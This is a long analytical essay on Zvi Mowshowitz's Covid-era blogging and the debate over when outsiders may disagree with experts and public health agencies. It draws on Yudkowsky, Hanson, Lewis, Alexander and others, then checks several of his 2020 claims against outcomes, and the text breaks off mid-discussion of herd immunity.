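# Zvi Mowshowitz on Covid, independent judgment and deference to institutions

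## The dispute over trusting experts, and where Mowshowitz stood before Covid

Zvi Mowshowitz is a former trader and game designer who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*. From 2020 to early 2023 he published regular analyses of the Covid pandemic, in which he often concluded that official bodies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were wrong and that a careful outsider could improve on their advice. Philosophers and economists have long argued over when non-experts may disagree with experts. Mowshowitz took a side in 2017, in an exchange among bloggers unrelated to disease.

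### Mowshowitz and the Covid posts

Mowshowitz came to epidemiology from games and markets. In *Bet on it*, an interview on the podcast Complex Systems, he said he spent roughly ten years playing and writing about the card game Magic: The Gathering for a living, then bet on sports, founded a personalised-medicine startup called MetaMed that did not work out, joined the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and traded cryptocurrency for a year or so. During the pandemic he was also designing a card game, Emergents, for which Fortune profiled him. People who bet and trade for a living get used to putting numbers on their beliefs and find out fairly quickly when they are wrong, but they don't learn virology that way. Mowshowitz counts himself part of the rationalist community, a loose online movement that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well. Its main forum, LessWrong,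 carried many of his Covid posts.

Mowshowitz's guide to his own archive, *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase*, lists *Coronavirus is Here*, from 2 March 2020, as his first public piece on Covid. He then wrote about whether the size of the initial viral dose matters, how many people each case infects, and a popular forecasting model that he called obvious nonsense. An online debate with the economist Robin Hanson pushed him to do more, and on 17 April he wrote the first of what became his weekly updates. The next, *My Covid-19 Thinking* (2020), came out six days later. On 31 May he published *My Current Model*, which he later recommended as a good place to look back and check his thinking.

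Mowshowitz wound down the series over several months. In *Covid 10/13/22* (2022) he limited the weekly post to Covid and related matters, and in *Covid 2/2/23* (2023) he had still not decided when to stop. He ended the series three weeks later with *Covid 2/23/23* (2023) and turned to AI.

### Deference, modesty and two ideas from probability

Deference means adopting an expert's or an institution's view because of who holds it, without judging the evidence oneself. A man defers if he has read nothing about masks and goes without one because a health agency told him to. Epistemic modesty is the view that people should give their own reasoning little or no more weight than that of others who are equally or better informed. A modest investor may feel sure that Google's shares will crash, but she decides not to bet on it because hedge funds with far more data are on the other side of the trade.

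The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a panel of experts endorses 80% of the true claims that reach it and 20% of the false ones. Its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4, so someone who began at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the panel would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the endorsement carries no information, however distinguished the members are. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

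### The exchange of 2017

*Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the opening chapter of Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, starts by arguing that nobody should expect to predict Microsoft's share price over the next few months better than the stock market does. Thousands of well-paid people are looking for errors in the price, anyone who finds one can get rich, and the trade that makes them rich also corrects the price. An error can last where those conditions don't hold.

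Yudkowsky's example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money. Only the Bank could change the money supply. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and an investor who saw the mistake could not profit from it, since share prices already reflected the bad policy. Standard economics therefore gave no reason to expect anyone to fix the problem, and Yudkowsky thought a reader of good economics blogs could recognise the mistake with some confidence. A careful friend asked him how he could claim to know this. Less than a month later the Bank, under a new governor, set out to double the money supply, and real growth of 2.3% followed after a downward trend.

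Yudkowsky himself calls the example cherry-picked. Growth after a policy change does not prove that the change caused it, and Nobel laureates had already criticised the Bank on the same grounds. At best, he once chose correctly between camps of economists, which is a smaller feat than seeing something the whole profession had missed.

Hanson (2017), in *Why Be Contrarian?*, targeted that gap. Yudkowsky had told his readers they could realistically hope to improve on civilisation's knowledge at most a couple of times in a lifetime, after years of work; to put together something better than the best official advice for their own use about once a year; and to pick the correct side in a running dispute between experts much more often. Hanson did not dispute the lifetime claim and thought the book made an excellent case for the yearly one. Experts compete for rewards inside their institutions,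 and those rewards only partly match what helps a client. For example, a driver with a GPS can beat the official road signs because the people who put up the signs also want to placate residents who dislike through-traffic.

Hanson argued that none of this helps a reader choose between experts who disagree. To do that, he said, the reader has to be more "meta-rational" than those experts, not just more so than the general public. By this he meant better at aiming for accuracy and at understanding what disagreement implies. Yudkowsky pointed to signs of meta-rationality, such as knowing Bayes' rule and having practised debiasing techniques, but offered no data showing that people with those signs pick the right side more often. Hanson added that an individual who beats the experts by acting directly loses that advantage when he, too, has to act through institutions. Hanson was not writing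 about pandemics, but his point applies to them, since a household can stay home two weeks early on its own judgment but cannot run a national testing programme.

Mowshowitz's answer, *You Have the Right to Think*, appeared on 27 November 2017. It is a mock declaration of rights, with one sentence per article. Given sufficient evidence, a person may disagree with the majority, with expert opinion, and even with honest and hardworking experts who all agree. That evidence may be of any kind: observations, arguments about the matter itself, or clues about the experts, including their incentives, their track record and how much attention they are paying. A person may also believe that nobody has attempted much of the important work, so that there are no experts to outperform. Some articles are aimed at Hanson. The rights extend beyond small and personal matters, and they hold even when one cannot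 name a specific institutional failure. Mowshowitz wrote that modesty arguments are mostly not about truth, and that being presented with one does not give a person the burden of proof. He also wrote that disagreement should be the exception, and in the closing line he made all the rights duties.

This is a manifesto, and Mowshowitz warned his readers that he was playing for applause. He gave no evidence that people who exercise these rights end up with truer beliefs. One commenter responded by proposing a "right" to mix advisable and inadvisable articles so thickly that nobody could refute them all. The complaint seems fair, because the declaration gives the same standing to claims that hardly anyone disputes and claims that are much harder to defend. Hardly anyone denies that enough evidence can justify disagreeing with experts, but another article lets a person disagree even with someone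 who, he admits, has better judgment and already knows all his facts and reasoning.

He explained more of his reasoning in Clearer Thinking's *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023). He said that people copy one another so heavily that a million of them may make very few independent attempts at anything, and that often nobody has tried the first idea that comes to mind. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, thought there is usually a hidden obstacle to such ideas, though not necessarily a good reason to leave them untried.

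### The case for modesty

At least one argument for modesty concerns only truth. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis (2017) argued that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally capable person. Lewis worked on catastrophic biological risks and would criticise amateur Covid analysis in 2020. His argument begins with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equal in every respect that bears on judging a question. They look at a tree, share all their reasons, and still disagree. Adam gives an 80% chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice gives 40%. An outsider who knows only these facts should say 60%, since he has no reason to favour either of them. But Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows about their equality. If Adam sticks to 80%, he is treating an opinion as better because it is his. He cannot justify this by saying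 that he looked closely at the leaves, because he already used them to arrive at 80% and would be counting them twice.

The gain grows with more people. If *n* people make guesses that centre on the truth, with independent errors of typical size σ, the typical error of their average is σ/√*n*. Averaging ten guesses cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

The argument depends heavily on people's errors being independent. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* people's errors has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*], and adding people never brings it below ρσ². At a correlation of one half, averaging a hundred people reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones. Averaging does not reduce a bias that everyone shares. Lewis discounts the worldwide majority for theism partly because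 believers do not reach their belief independently. The same discount would apply to a committee whose members read the same memos and fear the same minister.

Lewis wants amateurs to move nearly all the way to the view of people who know more than they do. Someone with a sundial who can also read an atomic clock should not average the two. He asks those who say the experts are biased, "How are you better?" The critic has to show that he is free of the bias himself, that the experts' greater knowledge does not make up for it, and that no other group of informed people would still be a better guide than he is. Lewis observes that a drug company wants evidence that its product works, and that such evidence is easier to get if the drug does work, so even a badly skewed system tends to lean towards the truth. He thinks the bold guesses of celebrated contrarians are right more often than chance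 but less than half the time, though this is an impression and he gives no tally.

Lewis still wants people to think for themselves. He recommends keeping two numbers, one based on their own judgment alone and one for what they believe all things considered, and publishing the first. Otherwise opinions get counted more than once. Suppose a third person, Charlie, also arrives at 40%. The average of the three is 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam, Charlie gets an average of 60%, which counts Adam's view one and a half times. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner as a model, because Sumner argues for his own theory of monetary policy yet says that a dictator who shared it should carry out the consensus policy. Sumner is also the blogger whom Yudkowsky named as knowing better than the Bank of Japan.

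Both camps appeal to a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Two ideal Bayesian reasoners (people who update perfectly by the rules of probability) who start from the same prior beliefs cannot have common knowledge that they disagree. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Beatrice's 40% is itself evidence about what she has seen, so Adam has to revise his own probability when he hears it. His new number is then evidence for her, and they keep revising until they agree. Hanson and Tyler Cowen extended the result to weaker assumptions. Hanson concludes that when people who regard each other as meta-rational can foresee that they will keep disagreeing, somebody is making a mistake.

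The theorem does not identify who is making the mistake or tell people to average their estimates. Lewis reports an example from the software developer Hal Finney. Two people each see a different one of two coins, and both coins show heads. Each puts the probability that both are heads at one half. When they share these estimates, each realises that the other must have seen heads, since anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. Both become certain, whereas averaging would have left them at one half. Lewis grants that simple averaging fails in such cases but expects it to give much the same results as a more exact rule elsewhere.

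The assumptions are also demanding, since people must share the same priors, update faultlessly and report their views honestly. Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics and says that he has learned to avoid disagreeing with two colleagues whose judgment he respects, but he sees no reason to think the conditions hold for most of humanity. A public agency is even less likely to meet them than a stranger is. Its announcements seldom report anyone's probability estimate, its officials may choose the wording for its effect on the public, and it does not revise an announcement on hearing what one reader thinks. Lewis's symmetry argument does not depend on Aumann's theorem, but it does assume that he is roughly right about how reliable the amateur is compared with the experts, which Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz dispute case by case.

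### Likely to be right, or free to disagree

The day after Mowshowitz's declaration, Sarah Constantin (2017) pointed out in *The Right to Be Wrong* that Yudkowsky and Hanson were asking when a person is likely to get the right answer by examining an issue himself, while Mowshowitz was talking about what a person has a right to do. If someone knows better than you in every relevant way, you will by definition be right more often by listening to her, so a right to disagree with her cannot be a claim about accuracy.

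Constantin considered what else it might mean. One sense is social. A free society does not punish people for false beliefs, and someone who fears ostracism while forming an opinion will think badly. Another sense is practical. Scientists and entrepreneurs have to make guesses that fail, and even a person who only wants accurate beliefs has to test some wrong ones to find out where the errors are. This does not excuse habits that make a person wrong more often. Her last sense is closer to a state of mind, a willingness to consider possibilities without flinching from the false ones. She suspected that people who insist on a right to disagree with their betters have too little of it.

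On this division, establishing that Mowshowitz was free to analyse a pandemic does not show that his analysis was good. Likewise, Lewis's arithmetic about accuracy is no reason for amateurs to keep quiet, and he says himself that knowledge would stagnate if everyone deferred.

### March 2020

Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, had warmly praised Yudkowsky's book in his *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. When a friend asked him about the new coronavirus on 4 February 2020, he took two minutes to reply that the ordinary flu was a much greater risk for now. By the end of March, both of the friend's parents had Covid. A widely shared article was urging the public to "flatten the curve of armchair epidemiology" by listening only to authorities such as the CDC. In *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020), Aaronson called this the exact opposite of what the past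 two months had taught. He compared it to resolving, after the 2008 financial crisis, to trust only the big rating agencies.

Many readers thought he was rejecting expertise, so he added a correction the next day. He had lost faith in official pronouncements from the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration, but had gained faith in his own ability to recognise people with good judgment, including expert epidemiologists and virologists. In the comments he named two medical experts who had been right early, Scott Gottlieb and Michael Lin. This position is narrower than the post's capital letters suggest. It also depends on being able to tell which experts to believe, a skill that Hanson had said nobody had shown amateurs to have.

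Aaronson thought his own failure was more emotional than intellectual. By the second half of February he accepted that millions might die, but he still took weeks to act as though he believed it. Mowshowitz, despite his talk of rights in 2017, was similarly slow. He warned friends and coworkers early but published nothing until March because, as he wrote in his guide to the archive, he too had wondered, "who am I to say something?" Constantin's distinction fits both men rather well, because they had formed a view but did not feel free to use it.

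One commenter, David Karger, asked Aaronson how many of the unofficial voices had turned out to be wrong, since someone's random guess will always come true. Aaronson answered that people who were right early deserve more trust, especially if they were right in detail and for the right reasons, and that contrarians who were wrong deserve little or none. He also proposed multiplying the usual adjustment by a thousand or so. That does not follow, because the gravity of a pandemic makes good judges more valuable but does not make a single correct warning better evidence of good judgment. A person who predicts disaster every year was certain to predict one in January 2020, while a good judge might have had an 80% chance of doing so. The likelihood ratio of good judge to habitual alarmist is then 0.8, so the warning is slight evidence that the person is an alarmist. Telling the two apart also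 requires counting their false alarms and checking a good number of separate claims.

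## Why official bodies would get things wrong, and who can do better by ignoring them

### Blame over the next two weeks

An outsider who has read fewer papers than the CDC's staff needs a reason to expect the agency's advice to be wrong. Mowshowitz gave his in the summary post of 31 May 2020, where he wrote that officials were looking for whatever words would keep blame away from them for another week or two. He thought this was all they still knew how to do, and that almost nobody who could reason about the physical world and cared about the answer had any power left.

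He called one result of this "sacrifices to the gods": burdensome measures that people take to avoid blame, without caring whether they work. His examples included sanitising packages, standing exactly six feet apart and waiting exactly two weeks. By then he thought surfaces carried little risk, but he admitted that he still found it hard to stop wiping his parcels, because anyone who skips it will feel at fault if something goes wrong. Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders debated on platforms exactly six feet apart. Mowshowitz thought six feet was about right if there had to be one number, but he objected to people treating it as the border between danger and safety, because risk falls gradually with distance and also depends on who is talking and for how long.

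The definition is hard to apply because it depends on motive. Mowshowitz said that worrying about surfaces had made sense early on, so wiping a parcel could have been a precaution in March even if it was a sacrifice by June. He also mentioned the best defence of crude rules, which is that most people can't follow guidance full of conditions. An agency that chose six feet for that reason did care whether the rule worked. Motives are easier to judge once the evidence changes, because an official who wanted a measure to work would drop it on learning that it didn't.

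Several readers disliked the post's language, including a heading that called most governments "lying liars" with no ability to plan. A European reader thought this sounded like a British and American problem, because governments elsewhere were locking down the worst-hit areas and leaving restaurants and zoos open in others. Mowshowitz replied that some countries had acted sanely, but none had both done the least harm it could and told its public the truth. Another reader said that "no ability to plan" is false of practically any organisation, and that a writer who gets this wrong deserves less trust on everything else. A defender answered that someone with thirty relevant beliefs has time to argue for only five, and that Mowshowitz had shown his reasoning in sixteen earlier posts. The critics were right about the wording, since governments that could not plan at all could not have paid millions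 of people to stay at home. But their objection does not refute the narrower claim that officials give too much weight to blame in the near future.

### Being right and keeping power

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a kinder explanation in *WebMD, And The Tragedy Of Legible Expertise* (2021). He ran a small online database about psychiatry, and readers kept asking him to add a rare side effect or a graver warning. Each request was reasonable, but he feared that granting them all would leave him with another WebMD. That huge medical website lists such similar side effects for aspirin and warfarin that he challenged readers to work out which drug is more dangerous. The answer is warfarin, which causes 40,000 emergency-room visits a year. A site with a million readers a day has to worry about lawsuits that nobody would bother to bring against him.

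Alexander thought the director of the CDC was in WebMD's position. Mowshowitz only has to be right, but she also has to keep power, or someone better at keeping it will replace her. Alexander imagines both of them reading the same papers on whether the virus spreads through the air. Mowshowitz sees which way the evidence leans and writes that it probably spreads that way. The director hears from a senator whose state's industries would suffer, a congressman who threatens her job if she raises another false alarm, and a university dean to whom she owes a favour. She announces that the evidence is not quite strong enough yet. Alexander meant this as an excuse for her. He believed she could form opinions at least as accurate as Mowshowitz's, and might be doing so in private when she decided on precautions for her own family.

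So making Mowshowitz the director would not help much. Alexander expected that Mowshowitz would learn to play politics and lose his advantage, that he would offend so many people that President Biden had to fire him, or that Biden would keep him and lose too much support to get other useful things done.

The contrast is somewhat too favorable to bloggers, because they need readers. When someone asked Mowshowitz why he had rushed out his reply to Alexander, he explained that interest in an online exchange halves in two days or less, and that a post written during the spike gets at least ten times the attention. Although nobody can fire a blogger for being dull, the need for attention gives him a reason to be quick and striking.

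### Consistent goals or trained habits

Mowshowitz was flattered but thought Alexander had made officials sound too rational. In his reply he separated two assumptions. The utility function hypothesis is that officials act as if they had a consistent set of goals, such as public health and their own survival, and traded them off against each other. The efficient action hypothesis is that outsiders cannot spot better actions than the ones officials already take. Mowshowitz named and rejected this second hypothesis, which resembles the claim that nobody can beat the market by picking shares.

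If nobody can improve on an official's actions, she behaves like a person with consistent goals, so the efficient action hypothesis implies the utility function hypothesis. But a director may have consistent goals and still choose badly because she misjudges the virus or what voters will reward. Mowshowitz also said that if the efficient action hypothesis is false, this is strong evidence against the utility function hypothesis. How strong depends on the starting probabilities. Let *u* be the initial probability that officials have consistent goals, and *e* the initial probability that nobody can improve on their actions. Learning that someone can improve on them should change *u* to (*u* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). If *u* was 60% and *e* was 10%, *u* falls only to 56%. If *e* was 50%, it falls to 20%. Few people who have dealt with a government agency would start with *e* at 50%, so a mistake by officials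 is weak evidence about whether they were weighing goals when they made it.

Mowshowitz himself thought that politicians and senior officials act mostly out of habit. Their careers have selected for people who avoid blame and don't visibly care about results, and these people keep behaving that way even when nothing is at stake. They learned their habits in slower times, when the consequences of a bad decision arrived after they had changed jobs. They have little time to look for good ideas, and everybody who brings them one has an agenda. He also thought they overestimated resistance to sensible changes, because each time a policy improved during the pandemic, most of the experts who had defended the old one accepted the new one at once.

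Mowshowitz wrote that appointing him director right away would almost certainly fail because he lacked the ordinary political skills. He claimed that someone who had those skills and used his judgment on the important questions would have a good chance. He proposed his father, Solomon Mowshowitz, for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Mowshowitz's test is to look at decisions with low political stakes. If officials are trading off goals, they should choose well when no senator or lobby cares about the outcome, but if they are acting out of habit, they should make bad decisions even then. He saw that the test is difficult to apply. Outsiders often can't see or measure political pressure, so a defender of the officials can always suppose there was some.

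Alexander answered in the comments that it made little difference whether the director wants to do good and needs power for it, or wants power and does some good to protect her reputation. Either way, she balances the two. She would never do something as harmful and unpopular as banning all antibiotics or telling everyone to drink colloidal silver, but her government did authorise the vaccines, which was useful and popular. He thought decisions that served neither aim were probably rare. He also doubted that anyone could settle by reasoning alone whether a bolder official would succeed, and pointed to Dominic Cummings, a former chief adviser to the British prime minister who had failed despite many advantages.

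Colloidal silver is too easy a test, because people with good habits avoid it as reliably as people with goals do. A fairer test would have one group of judges rate the political stakes of many small technical decisions, and a second group rate the quality of those decisions without seeing the first group's ratings. If Alexander is right, quality should rise as the stakes fall. It would also help to know what officials did at home. If a director opened her own windows while her agency doubted airborne spread, she was making a trade-off. If she wiped her groceries, she had probably come to believe her own guidance. One commenter noticed that Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious-disease adviser, seemed aware and even amused that he had said false things to encourage the right amount of caution, which looks more like pursuing a goal than like reflex. Another suggested that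 a committee may agree on a policy nobody wants because it is two in the morning and everyone wants to go home, in which case the agency as a whole has no goals even though each member has sensible ones.

If Alexander is right, a reader of official advice can work out who was pressuring the director and correct for it. That won't be enough if Mowshowitz is right, because the advice may be wrong even where nobody pressured her, and the reader has to check the facts themselves.

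### Whose outsider to trust

Alexander had known Mowshowitz for ten years and thought in much the same way, so he felt he could tell that Mowshowitz gave better advice than the CDC, which a stranger could not have done by comparing their titles. Alexander called expertise "legible" when a stranger could recognise it from titles and offices. He described officials such as Fauci as legibly mediocre and Mowshowitz as illegibly great.

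Alexander's own policy was always to trust Mowshowitz, but he said that this doesn't scale, because someone else will always trust a friend in a MAGA cap who says that the coronavirus is fake. Most people who reject expert advice do worse than the experts. Even those who do better may not be able to do much on their own. Alexander's household locked down two weeks before the official order, but most of its members' workplaces stayed open until the government closed them, and he thought they would have stayed open forever without the experts.

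Alexander and the man with the conspiracy-minded friend both trust somebody whose thinking they find congenial and whose past claims seem to them to have come true. Alexander conceded that selection bias might have affected his own choice, but said he had trusted the same few bloggers before the pandemic. That makes the bias less of a concern, since he did not choose them after seeing who turned out right, but he still kept no tally of how often they were right.

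A reader who adopts Alexander's policy is deferring, and uses his own judgment only to choose whom to believe. The May 2020 post somewhat encourages this, because it states conclusions and leaves the evidence to earlier posts. One reader said it would convince nobody who didn't already trust the author. Someone who works through the data in the other posts, and could find a mistake there, is judging for himself. Most regular readers probably do some of both.

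The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asked how a novice can decide between two people who both claim expertise. The novice can look at how well they argue, how many other experts agree, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right. Goldman thought the track record might be the best guide. A novice who can't follow the calculation behind a predicted eclipse can still check whether it happens. Goldman also pointed out that followers who would agree with whatever their guru said add no evidence by agreeing. Alexander's endorsement of Mowshowitz is stronger evidence than a blind follower's, since he could have disagreed, but the two share a style of thought, which helps Alexander appreciate Mowshowitz's good arguments and also makes him more likely to fall for bad ones.

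Neil Levy was less encouraging. In *Do Your Own Research!* (2022), he argued that laypeople who investigate a technical question to settle it are likely to end up further from the truth than if they had accepted expert testimony. He still saw value in reading widely for understanding, as long as the reader does not expect to overturn the experts. Levy's advice suits most people, who have no special reason to think themselves good judges. But it assumes that the testimony reports what the experts believe, and both Mowshowitz and Alexander doubted that this was true of public agencies' statements.

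### Bounded distrust

Bounded distrust is a way to use an unreliable source, such as an agency or a news outlet, without believing or rejecting everything it says. It depends on knowing which kinds of falsehood the source will and won't tell. Alexander set out the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Bounded Distrust* (2022) with the example of a liberal who sees Fox News report, with live footage, that a gunman has shot twenty people at Yankee Stadium. The liberal believes the report even though he thinks Fox is badly biased, because Fox slants stories but doesn't make up mass shootings.

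Alexander treats scientific experts the same way. Swedish authorities brought misconduct cases against researchers who had found that immigrants committed a disproportionate share of some crimes, and he took this as a sign of political bias. Yet he knew of no expert who had flatly stated that immigrants to Sweden commit no more crime than natives. He concluded that experts may suppress an awkward finding but rarely sign their names to a clear falsehood, so he believes climate scientists when they jointly say that humans are warming the planet. He described judging experts this way as a difficult skill, and thought that people who lack it may be safer distrusting everyone than believing everyone.

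Mowshowitz's answer, *On Bounded Distrust* (2022), opens with twelve points of agreement. They include that no institution always tells the truth, that some lies have worse consequences for the speaker than others, and that a statement is credible when lying would do the speaker too much harm. Another is that when officials hint at something but conspicuously avoid saying it outright, this is strong evidence that it is false. Mowshowitz disagreed about how far the rules limiting official lies still hold. He thought they had largely held in 1995 and that a person could plausibly have believed in them in 2015. By 2022, he argued, breaking them had few consequences, and an institution could even be punished for being seen to keep them.

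Mowshowitz estimated how likely the report of a stadium shooting was to be true. If Fox showed live footage, he was practically certain (1 minus epsilon), because the claim was specific, viewers would soon discover a lie, and the story went against the interests of a network that opposes gun control. If the report came without footage from MSNBC or CNN, which he thinks like to label incidents mass shootings, his probability fell to about 0.95, and he would double-check if his life depended on it.

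That is still a lot of trust. Even if the chance of a mass shooting at a given stadium on a given day were one in 10,000, which is surely too high, raising it to 95% would take a likelihood ratio of about 190,000. Mowshowitz expected that he and Alexander would treat most such reports almost identically.

His evidence for a decline is thinner than his evidence for dishonesty. He gave recent examples of misleading journalism but no count from earlier decades, and he said he was unsure how old the old rules were. One reader replied that the press had always covered science this badly, and gave nuclear power as an example. Another reviewed what health officials had said about masks in March 2020. The CDC had said that it did "not recommend" them for healthy people, and Fauci had said that a mask might block a droplet but would not give perfect protection. Neither had said that masks do nothing,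 which is the kind of evasion Alexander would expect. Someone answered that a tweet from the US Surgeon General could fairly be read to mean that masks do nothing, at least for the general public. On that reading, one tweet by so senior an official is enough to show that the line between evasion and false statement was not firm, but it doesn't show whether the line had been firmer in 1995.

### Dissenters in office

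Alexander's forecast about outsiders in power was roughly tested under the second Trump administration. Jay Bhattacharya was a Stanford professor who had co-written the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 statement against lockdowns. He became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in April 2025, according to Jekielek (2026), in *Dr. Jay Bhattacharya on How the NIH Is Rethinking Autism*, and by February 2026 he was also running the CDC. That month, in *The test of open dialogue*, former county health officer Matt Willis recalled that Bhattacharya had long asked health agencies to tolerate disagreement, and wondered whether he would do so now that he was in charge.

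The next month the CDC's weekly journal was due to publish a study which found that Covid vaccination had halved emergency visits and hospital admissions over the winter. The study had passed the agency's scientific review, but Bhattacharya delayed it over its methods and then rejected it. CIDRAP News' *CDC blocks publication of report showing COVID vaccine efficacy* pointed out that the CDC had long used the same methods and had just published a flu vaccine study based on them. Cohen (2026), in *After pulling vaccine study, Bhattacharya criticizes long-running CDC publication*, reported that Bhattacharya complained that the journal uses no external reviewers, and that former CDC officials defended its internal ones. The study was published elsewhere in June, and a critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the findings had not suited the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an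 outspoken opponent of the Covid vaccines. CBS News' *Senate confirms Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director* records that the Senate confirmed Schwartz as permanent director in August by 51 votes to 44. Bhattacharya was still director of the NIH in mid-November.

This looks like Alexander's first outcome, the outsider who learns politics. But Bhattacharya says he distrusts the CDC's methods, and if he is sincere, he would have held the study back anyway. He is also a poor stand-in for Mowshowitz. His Stanford chair made his expertise highly legible, and his views on Covid policy were well known when the administration chose him, so he seldom had to choose between those views and his job. Alexander was predicting what happens to someone with unusually good judgment, and people dispute whether Bhattacharya had shown that in 2020.

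Others did not last. The White House fired Susan Monarez as CDC director in August 2025. Reports quoted by Gruber (2025) say Kennedy had asked her to step down amid disagreements over vaccine policy. Marty Makary, another critic of Covid policy, ran the FDA for 13 months and resigned in May 2026. Kennedy had decided to remove him, according to an Associated Press story summarised in This Was News' *News on May 12, 2026* (2026). Makary had angered drug executives, vaping lobbyists and anti-abortion groups. His deputy Vinay Prasad resigned after three months, came back two weeks later, and left for good in April 2026 during an investigation into complaints from his staff (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026). Monarez and Makary fit Alexander's second outcome quite well, though Monarez was not an outsider critic. Her firing also bears on Alexander's reasons for optimism, since in 2021 he had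 praised a system in which a CDC director could contradict the president and keep the job.

Mowshowitz judged these officials one decision at a time. In *Medical Roundup #7*, written in early 2026, he welcomed Makary's idea of selling most drugs without a prescription unless they are unsafe, addictive or need monitoring. He then condemned the FDA for refusing to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, repeating the phrase *delenda est* ("must be destroyed") that he had used about the agency in May 2020. Moderna had spent over $750 million on a trial with some 40,000 participants, and those who got the vaccine had about 26% less flu-like illness than the comparison group. The FDA objected that the comparison group should have received a stronger existing vaccine. Moderna said the agency had earlier accepted the design. Mowshowitz applied bounded distrust to the regulator and believed Moderna, reasoning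 that no company spends that much without checking first.

The agency softened its position about a week after its refusal, following a public outcry. Prasad had reportedly overruled staff who were ready to do the review. That is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's 2020 account, because an official who only wanted to avoid blame for two weeks would have let the review go ahead. Prasad may have acted from conviction. He may also have been trying to please Kennedy, in which case he is more like Alexander's director, who has to keep power as well as be right.

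## How his Covid judgments turned out

An outsider with public data could easily give worse advice than officials do, even if fear of blame makes the officials' advice poor. Mowshowitz made enough definite claims in 2020 that some of them can be checked against what happened later.

### The forecast of 60,000 deaths

In April 2020 prominent people in the US were repeating a forecast by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington that about 60,000 Americans would die of Covid. Mowshowitz read the institute's description of its model and found that the model counted four measures: closing schools, closing non-essential businesses, telling people to stay at home, and restricting travel. Once a state had adopted any three, the model treated it as having done what Wuhan did and projected that deaths would soon fall to zero. But Wuhan had blockaded apartment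 buildings and taken suspected cases away for isolation, while New York was still running its subway.

He then worked out that the forecast implied New York's last death would come on 20 May. Since deaths follow infections by about three weeks, that meant nobody in the state could catch the virus after April. The institute had published a range of 38,242 to 162,106 deaths for an earlier version. But Mowshowitz thought even the central figure was close to the best that could happen, and he offered to bet heavily against it. By the end of May more than 100,000 Americans had died. The count at the end of the year was between 353,000 and 380,000, depending on the source, although the model's forecasts ran only to August.

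*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared the same model's forecasts of daily deaths in each state with the actual numbers. The actual number should fall outside a 95% prediction interval about 5% of the time. With the first version of the model, next-day deaths fell outside the interval in 51% to 76% of states. The April versions had no better central estimates, but their intervals missed much less often, mainly because they were wider.

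This supports Mowshowitz's low opinion of the model but not his particular complaint. Around the time he wrote, the next-day forecasts predicted more deaths than occurred. From 17 April they predicted too few. The fault he found was in the forecasts for the following months, and he could find it without new data because the assumption was written down.

Many experts had never believed the low number. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) cites a mid-March survey in which 18 specialists in modelling infectious disease gave a combined estimate of 195,000 American deaths that year. On 31 March, government scientists had announced a high-end figure of 240,000. So Mowshowitz did better than one influential model and the people relying on it, which is closer to picking the right side in a dispute between experts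 than to outdoing epidemiologists as a whole.

### The claims of May 2020

Mowshowitz's summary post of 31 May covered far more ground, and the results are mixed.

| Claim | Official or rival view | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaces carry little risk | The CDC said surfaces were probably not the main route, but many people were still disinfecting parcels | Held up |
| An activity is 5–10 times riskier indoors than outdoors | English rules still barred most garden visits in December 2020 | Right direction; the multiple was a guess |
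| Cloth masks on both people cut risk by 25%, and probably by 50–75% | The CDC had recommended cloth masks since April; Lewis had doubts | Some benefit is likely, but the higher figures look optimistic |
| 0.5–1% of infected people die | Experts surveyed in April put it at about 1% | Close |
| Herd immunity arrives near 25% infected in most places | A UK government report put it at about 70% | Much too low |
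| Reopening had little effect in Georgia and Texas | Critics expected a surge | Both states later had one |

Readers offered two counterexamples to Mowshowitz's view on surfaces, a possible case in Singapore and a hospital outbreak in South Africa. He accepted that infections from surfaces must sometimes happen, but pointed out that the "surface" in the hospital may have been a nurse who touched one patient and then another, which is a much more direct route than a delivery box.

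A rough check against figures he published later supports his fatality estimate. In December he cited a projection that 19.2% of Americans, or about 64 million people, had been infected by the 9th. Some 353,000 had died by the end of the month, which allows three weeks for the last of those infections to prove fatal and gives a rate of 0.56%. If official counts missed a third of deaths, as he believed, the rate was 0.83%. Recchia and colleagues used estimates from Imperial College London to arrive at 1.18% for the UK and 0.455% for the world, whose population is younger. The experts they surveyed had given similar answers in April, so Mowshowitz's estimate was right but not ahead of expert opinion.

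His worst claim was about herd immunity, which begins when enough people are immune that each case infects, on average, fewer than one other person. In the simplest model, if each case would infect four people in a population with no immunity, 75% must be immune. Mowshowitz objected that people with many contacts are both likelier to catch the virus and likelier to pass it on. They become immune first, so spread slows faster than the simple model predicts.

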